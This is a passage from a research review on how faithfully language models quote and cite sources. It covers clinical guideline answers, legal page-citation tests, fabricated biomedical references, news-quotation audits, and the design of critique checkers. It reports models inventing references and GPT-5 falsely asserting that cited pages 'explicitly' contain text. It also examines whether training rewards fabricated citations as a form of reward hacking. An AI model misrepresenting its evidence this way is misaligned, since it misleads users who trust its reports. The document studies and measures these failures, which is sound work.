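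The four stronger models lost almost nothing until the final step. Claude Opus 5 had 645 claims with at least one verified quotation. The judge rated 244 fully supported, 399 partly supported and 2 unsupported, and found no contradictions. Completely irrelevant quotations were therefore very rare, and the usual problem was a claim that included more than its quotation supported.

In one example, Claude Opus 5 recommended that a patient take 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted from a guideline included the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, so a clinician would have to open the guideline to confirm the timing.

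The researchers call this an unsupported addition. It was the main fault in 347 of the 401 Claude Opus 5 claims without full support. Another 40 claims were stronger than the quotation, for example turning "may consider" into "should". Of the rest, nine applied a recommendation to a wider group of patients than the quotation did, and five turned an association into a cause.

The judge found full support for 38% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer claims, which contain more details to support, but length explains only a small part of the difference. In claims of under 25 words, the rates were 59.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 81.0% for GPT-5.4. In claims of 35 words or more, they were 28.1% and 72.1%. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short, medium and long claims as GPT-5.4, with its own success rate for each length, its overall rate would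 have been about 45%.

The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the gap either. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of a cited claim, but Gemini fully supported almost twice as many of its claims. Claude Opus 5 seems to have quoted enough text overall but left out the words needed to support some details of its claims.

### Evidence the models had read but not quoted

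The researchers then tested whether the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. For Claude Opus 5, they took the 345 partly supported claims whose main fault was an unsupported addition. For each one, they gave another model the question, the claim and all of those sections, and asked it to copy out passages that supported the whole claim. Software then searched the sections for the copied passages and discarded any it couldn't find.

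This test recovered evidence for 316 of the 345 claims. With the 244 that already had full support, the total was 560 of 658 claims, or 85.1%. The same test raised GPT-5.4's share from 75.6% to 92.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6%, because the test started from partly supported claims and many of Haiku's claims had no valid quotation.

Claude Opus 5 therefore probably took most of the extra details from the guidelines without quoting the relevant words. The test can't prove this, since the model may have remembered a detail from training that also appeared in the guideline. Either way, the evidence was available to quote. The result also depends on the model that searched for the missing evidence. Software confirmed that the passages it found existed, but the researchers describe no separate check of whether those passages supported the claims.

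The instruction to keep quotations short caused part of the problem. When a second version of the prompt asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", quotations became 27% longer on average. The share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, while the rate of verbatim quotation barely changed for most models.

These figures probably overstate the improvement slightly. When the researchers repeated the original test twice, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so its first result of 37.1% was unusually low. Compared with the average of the three runs, the new prompt added about 13 points for Claude Opus 5 and 10 for GPT-5.4. That is still a large gain for changing one instruction, but almost half of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support.

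### How far to trust a model judge

All these support figures depend on the judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was run at least three times on each claim, with the majority verdict used. To validate it, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts, which were 30 fully supported, 30 partly supported and 10 neither. Their labels matched the judge's on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims, and each other's on 91.4%.

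In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the person. Both people accepted all 30 of its "fully supported" verdicts, but one upgraded four of the partly supported claims to full support and the other upgraded five. This is probably because the judge is instructed to choose the less favorable verdict when it can't decide between two.

If people upgraded the same proportion of all partly supported claims, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 46%, and GPT-5.4's from 76% to about 79%. The sample is too small for an exact correction, but the judge's strictness can't explain the gap between the two models.

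The researchers also tried two other judges. GPT-5 mini gave almost the same results, but Grok 4.3 was stricter and found full support for only 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's cited claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. The ranking of these two models is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

Model judges did about as well in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a study of AI search. Three model judges agreed with one human annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of 101 claims. Two people who both labelled another 49 claims agreed on 87.8%. GPT-5.2 was stricter than one of the annotators and flagged 12 claims that this person considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast was relatively lenient. A later Grok model was the strictest judge in the clinical study, so a developer can't assume that a model family will be equally strict on a new task.

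Developers often validate a judge by testing whether its overall scores match people's preferences between two answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, conclude that this test works best for ranking whole systems. Finding out whether a judge can assess one property, such as citation support, requires expert labels for that property.

The final verdict can be wrong even with an existence check and a separate judge. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models propose quotations for and against a claim. Software checks that the quotations exist. Another model, the auditor, then assesses what each one establishes. The auditor's input does not include the side each quotation was proposed for. A finding counts only if the auditor's assessment matches the proposal,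 and software determines the verdict from the remaining findings.

On 300 claims, 77% to 81% of this system's verdicts were correct, depending on which models filled the roles. A single small model that read the evidence once was right in 75% of the cases it decided. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different model family, did not make the verdicts more reliable. The system declined to decide on almost half of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues measured only whether the verdicts were correct, so some correct verdicts may rest on poor quotations.

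### The right case, the wrong page

Legal citations usually name a case and often a page, because a court decision can be long and cover several issues. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice when the page doesn't support the claim. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. The original citations served as correct examples, and Verma created incorrect ones in three ways:

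- **Easy:** replace the citation with one to an unrelated case.
- **Medium:** replace it with another case cited in the same document.
- **Hard:** keep the case but change the page number.

In the hard version, a model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the page now cited. It had to say whether the page supported the claim and explain why. It didn't have to find the case or read the whole decision.

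The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors but approved 39.4% to 63.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 17.3% to 48.5% in briefs. More capable models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 approved the most wrong pages in court opinions, though it also rejected the fewest correct citations. Reasoning before answering reduced GPT-5.4's error rate on opinions from 51.5% to 40.2%.

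Some changed pages may have supported the claim by chance, which would make the models look worse than they were. Three legal analysts labelled samples from both datasets and agreed with the expected labels, on average, for 88% of citations in opinions and 84% in briefs. This uncertainty in the labels is too small to explain the highest error rates.

One paragraph was about a securities case against Donald Trump's casino company. It quoted the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context", which is on page 364 of the decision. Verma changed the page to 371, where the court describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and said the case "explicitly says" something similar, but the sentence GPT-5 quoted was not on the page.

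For roughly two thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 approved, it wrote that the page expressly stated or directly supported something that wasn't there. In another case, it wrote that a page "includes this exact language" when the language was on a different page. A lawyer reading such an explanation might reasonably assume that GPT-5 had found the passage.

The pages were usually on a related subject, since they came from the same case. Verma concludes that the models treated a shared topic as support. That would also explain why they caught the easy errors, where the topic was different.

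### Why the string search should come first

Most of the hard examples contained a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly approved, the quoted words were missing from the cited page, so a string search could have prevented almost all of these errors. This doesn't mean that the missing quotations caused the errors, because changing the page would remove the quoted words from most examples with quotations, including the ones GPT-5 caught.

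Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to check whether the quoted words were on the page, to reject pages that merely covered the same topic, and to claim that a page stated something only if the words or a close paraphrase were there. The table shows the results for court opinions, as percentages.

| Model | Wrong pages approved, original prompt | Wrong pages approved, stricter prompt | Correct citations rejected, original prompt | Correct citations rejected, stricter prompt |
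|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 11.6 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 40.2 | 26.8 | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5 | 48.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7 | 32.3 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8 | 22.1 | 11.9 | 36.4 |

The models approved fewer wrong pages but rejected more correct citations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase in rejected correct citations was larger than the decrease in approved wrong pages. The prompt also did not make GPT-5 check quotations reliably. Its detection rate rose by 14.1 points on examples with a quotation and by 10.5 points on those without one. If it had been comparing the words, the improvement on examples with quotations should have been much larger.

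A text search takes very little compute, and it won't match a passage just because the topic is the same. If the words aren't on the cited page, software can search the rest of the decision. If they appear elsewhere, the page number is wrong and the software can correct it. If they appear nowhere in the decision, the quotation is miscopied or invented. A model is needed only to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and the software can give it the passage with the surrounding text.

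The search still has to allow for the square brackets and ellipses that lawyers use in quotations. One of the test paragraphs quotes a sentence beginning "[I]t is the duty of the courts", which an exact search would miss even on the correct page.

Software should also check the judge's explanation. As in OpenNovelty, the system could require the judge to quote the words that support its verdict, and count an approval only if the quotation is verified. This would probably have caught many of GPT-5's false explanations, though a judge could still quote a real but irrelevant sentence.

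*Who Checks the Citations?* covers the case where a model has to find the legal sources itself. Its test set contains 1,300 passages, many with deliberate errors. With search tools, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though only one or two words had been replaced by synonyms. It found 83.2% of the claims that misrepresented a case, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers.

Page numbers were hard to check partly because about a fifth of the court opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a deliberate error. Claude Opus 4.8, using a different set of tools, was right in 76.1% of its flags but found fewer errors overall. Some of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the models also found more than ten mistakes that the original human authors had made.

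### What carries over to critiques

The case for searching first applies at least as strongly to critiques, because the software always has the text under review.

The percentages for support do not carry over to critiques, because a quotation in a medical answer is the evidence that the claim is true, while a quotation in a critique is the text being criticized. The evidence that this text is wrong often comes from elsewhere.

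The clinical judge would therefore reject many good critiques. Its instructions allow no evidence except the quotation. If a critique quotes `[[]] * n` and comments that all the lists are one shared list, the judge should answer that the quotation doesn't support the comment, because a rater would need to know how Python works or run the code to verify it. If a critique quotes "The loop terminates when n is zero" and comments that it doesn't terminate, the judge should call this a contradiction, although the comment may be a correct objection.

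A support check for critiques must test whether the comment is about the quoted passage, whether it describes the passage correctly, and whether the fault is real. The clinical results are most relevant to the first two. A critic may well quote one line but comment on three, just as the medical answers included details that their quotations left out. Asking the critic for quotations that cover every point should help, and software could search the reviewed text for passages that the critic did not quote.

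A critic can sometimes add a second quotation to show that the fault is real. If a paper contradicts itself, the critique can quote both conflicting sentences. A critique of `[[]] * n` could quote the warning in the Python documentation. OpenNovelty's paired quotations work the same way and give the judge two passages to compare. For code, a failing test is usually better evidence than another quotation.

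In the method of Pavlíček and colleagues, the auditor didn't know which side had proposed a quotation, so it couldn't simply agree with that side. A critique checker could similarly show a model the quoted passage and the surrounding text, ask what is wrong with the passage, and only then reveal the comment. A matching answer would be some evidence for the criticism, while a different answer would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might have missed the fault.

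People may not agree on which claim a criticism targets either. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) collected 168 criticisms of claims from 60 reviews of rejected conference papers. Annotators could link only 120 of them to a specific claim in the paper. In a pilot on five reviews, annotators often linked the same criticism to different claims. Their agreement was 28.5 out of 100 when the claims had to be identical, and 45.8 with partial credit for similar wording. Four models, including GPT-4o and o1, agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other.

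The annotators also disagreed about whether the criticisms were well founded. Their agreement was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the two people who labelled the medical claims reached 0.85 on a similar scale. A judge of critiques is therefore unlikely to match human verdicts 90% of the time, and a low score could reflect disagreement between people as much as errors by the judge.

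Later editing can also make a good quotation harder to check. Ou and colleagues asked models to make reviewers' criticisms more specific, and some of the rewritten versions lost line numbers and quotation marks. One reviewer had quoted a claim about splitting text and given its line number. GPT-4o kept the criticism but removed the quotation marks and line number, so readers could no longer find the claim easily and software had no marked quotation to search for. A system that rewrites its critiques could avoid this by keeping the quotations in a separate field, as *Attributable by Construction* does.

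## Reference and news audits: how often models invent what they cite

Language models that supply references from memory often invent them. In a 2026 test of 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a biomedical paper that matched nothing in four large indexes. AI assistants that search the web also misquote the news. In 2025, journalists found that about one in eight answers containing quotations had significant problems with them. Neither figure measures how often critic models misquote, because a critic can copy from the text in its input.

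### Filling in a missing reference

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They asked models from eight developers for the missing reference, including its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier (a PubMed number or a DOI, each of which identifies a single paper). The models had no web search, so they had to rely on memory.

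Software looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

- verifiable (30.9%): the title matches a real paper, and an identifier leads to that paper
- partial match (12.0%): the title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it
- fabricated (55.4%): the title matches no paper in the indexes
- declined (1.7%): the model refused to supply a reference

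A title counted as a possible match if its SequenceMatcher ratio with a real title was at least 0.90, and a person then reviewed each possible match. The review removed false matches but didn't cover references to real papers that scored below 0.90. For example, if a model leaves "randomised" out of the title "A randomised trial of aspirin for stroke prevention", the ratio is 80/91, or about 0.88, and the reference would count as fabricated. Some of the 55.4% may therefore be real papers with incorrect titles, although many of the titles were probably much further from any real one.

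The choice of passages may also have raised the rate. For 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published fabrication, so there was no real original to recall, though a model could still have named another suitable paper. The invented references were mostly new, with an average title similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications.

Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The five models released in 2026 averaged 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%, so which model looks more reliable depends on whether the total includes refusals.

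When models named a real paper, they often got its authors wrong. Among verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically, the model named the first author correctly and invented the others. The table compares three models that were about equally good at naming real papers.

| Model | Verifiable (%) | Authors correct, among verifiable (%) | Every field correct, among all responses (%) |
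|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 54.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 48.1 |

### Training and requests for citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes the model invent more citations. The training could have this effect if it rewards answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

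The main experiment used three series of open models, one each at 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each series included the base model, trained only to predict text, and the versions after each of three further stages of training. All twelve versions answered 900 questions about US court cases, academic papers and medical research. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

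On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the increase came from the first stage of further training, when a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from later training on human preferences.

With three more models added, the increase was, if anything, slightly less steep for obscure works than for well-known ones. Naboulsi had predicted that it would be steepest for obscure works, where a model is most likely to guess.

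Part of the increase comes from the final versions citing more often. On average, the base models cited something in only about 15% of their answers, compared with 80% for the final versions. An answer without citations can't contain a fabricated one, so the base models' low rate doesn't show that the citations they did give were accurate.

The result was clearer when Naboulsi changed only the prompt. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% for models trained beyond the base stage. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A model may have learned that citations earn rewards, or may just be following the instruction to provide two.

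Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on surface features such as the number and format of citations, with no information about which cited works existed. It scored the final version's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance, so the scorer was mostly rewarding quantity. CriticGPT's search had a similar weakness because it gave a bonus for each highlight without checking that the highlighted code existed.

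### Fabricated or only not found

The twelve models produced 40,840 citations. Naboulsi's software searched for them in five databases. It confirmed 21.7% as real, classed 42.9% as fabricated and left 35.4% as unverifiable. Legal citations that it couldn't match counted as unverifiable, for example, because many court decisions are missing from academic indexes.

The same search results give very different fabrication rates depending on how the unverifiable citations are counted:

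| Treatment of unverifiable citations | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Counted as not fabricated | 42.9% |
| Left out of the total | 66.4% |
| Counted as fabricated | 78.3% |

Topaz and colleagues had no unverifiable category, so the last rule is the closest to theirs. Their 55.4% therefore can't be compared directly with Naboulsi's 42.9%.

A language model with web search then judged the 31,980 citations that the databases had not confirmed and found about 43% of them to be real. A hand check of 45 of these found that 43 were real, so a failed database search was often a poor sign of fabrication. The databases also confirmed citations that were not real. Only 12 of 20 confirmed citations were real, and Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 more.

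Few citations remained unverifiable after judging, and counting them all as fabricated raised the fabrication rate for the final versions on obscure works only from 56.7% to 59.4%.

Naboulsi alone hand-checked a sample of 150 citations and found that 78% of those the judge had labeled fabricated really were. The judge also labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations in the run fabricated but 49.1% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no clear sign that this shift distorted the main comparisons, but a team that uses a model for support checks should test it again during a long run.

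### Quotations in AI news answers

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. BBC News reported that the BBC lifted its website's usual block on AI chatbots for the tests. Journalists with expertise in each topic reviewed the answers. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations sourced from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited.

A larger audit followed with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions. A typical prompt was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" In all, 271 journalists evaluated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

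For quotations, the journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, meaning issues that could materially mislead a reader. The broadcasters' project teams then reviewed every significant issue. The table covers the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

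| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4.2 | 22.6 | 70.5 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity | 311 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 61.7 | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 10.7 | 24.8 | 60.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini | 290 | 20.3 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 10.0 |
| All four | 1,053 | 12.2 | 27.6 | 55.4 | 4.8 |

The 12% figure includes only significant issues. Including minor ones raises it to about 40%. Journalists chose "don't know" most often for Gemini, probably because many of its answers had no usable links to check against.

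One Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained three bad quotations. Two were in neither the cited articles nor any other source the journalists could find. The third changed a union leader's complaint about "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". An exact-match check would reject all three, although the third is closer to a paraphrase than an invention.

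Other errors would have passed an existence check. ChatGPT attributed a description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky. The words are in the cited article, but a Ukrainian minister said them. The audit gives a single rating for both kinds of error, so its 12% covers misattributed quotations as well as words missing from the source.

The fall from 13% to 12% between the two audits doesn't show an improvement, because the BBC's figure is a share of quotations and the EBU's is a share of answers. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share of quotations with significant errors in the EBU audit could be well below 12%. When the BBC compared its own results from the two rounds, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, fell from 31% to 25%.

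Both audits are now old. DW, one of the broadcasters involved, said the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results.

### Recall, search and copying

A critic that quotes `[[]] * n` only has to copy text from its input, while a model that cites a paper from memory must have learned the title, authors and identifier in training. A model can be bad at recalling papers and good at copying text, so we can't estimate its error rate on one task from the other.

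Researchers have tested Claude Opus 4.6 on both tasks. Topaz and colleagues' results imply that it fabricated between 13.0% and 22.4% of references. The lower limit is the lowest rate among models that rarely declined, and the upper limit counts everything except its verifiable references. When Kartáč and colleagues gave the same model veterinary articles to quote from, it fabricated only 0.3% of its excerpts. The two studies define fabrication differently, but that can't explain a gap of at least fortyfold.

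The news assistants are an intermediate case. They could search the web, but the broadcasters saved only the answers and their links, which don't show what text an assistant had in its input. When an assistant misquoted someone, it may have miscopied the cited article, used another page or relied on memory. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war", but he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's journalist thought the error probably came from other outlets, which had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war. A critic with a single text in its input has fewer opportunities to mix up its sources.

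Some parts of a critique depend on the model's recall. If a critique includes a claim that an earlier paper already described a method, and no search has supplied that paper, the model may have invented the reference, as in Topaz and colleagues' test. The same risk arises if the software cuts a long text to fit the model's input and the model quotes from the missing part. Quotations from the text under review and references to outside works should therefore have separate error rates.

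The two reference studies also provide little evidence on whether real sources support the claims that cite them. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages. Naboulsi planned a category for real works that don't support the claim, but the judge never used it. Researchers did check support in the clinical and legal tests, and they found that real sources often failed to support the claims.

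### Measuring invention in critiques

An invented source can look just like a real one, and this finding does apply to critiques. A made-up reference often has a plausible title and an identifier that leads to an unrelated paper. Perplexity put one of the invented quotations about the Birmingham strike under the heading "Key Quotes" and attributed it to a council spokesperson. Deutsche Welle's journalists called the assistants' answers "convincing when you first read them", and some reviewers needed several hours to check a single answer. A rater can't recognise a false quotation in a critique by its style either, but software can search the criticised text for it in a fraction of a second.

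A model's internal activity may contain signs of fabrication that a reader can't see. Naboulsi trained a small classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. On new questions, the classifier separated fabricated citations from real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing on citations. This approach requires access to the model's internals. For quotations of a known text, a string search is simpler and more reliable.

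Individual rates for the 26 models run from 10.2% to 98.4%, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of them. Match rates for copied text also vary widely, so developers should test the critic they intend to use on the kind of text it will review.

Checks of quoted spans should also report false quotations both as a share of all comments and as a share of all quotations. A critic that quotes only when its confidence is high will have few false quotations, just as Claude Opus 4.8 had few fabricated references partly because it declined so often. Reporting both shares would help distinguish critics that quote accurately from those that rarely quote. An "unverifiable" category is necessary only for text from a damaged PDF, where a search may fail because of a conversion error.

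Requiring a quotation for every comment may have drawbacks. The models in Naboulsi's experiment fabricated more when the prompt demanded citations. When the prompt instead described admitting uncertainty as better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. A critic required to quote may pick an irrelevant line, so its prompt could allow comments without quotations when no single passage shows the fault.
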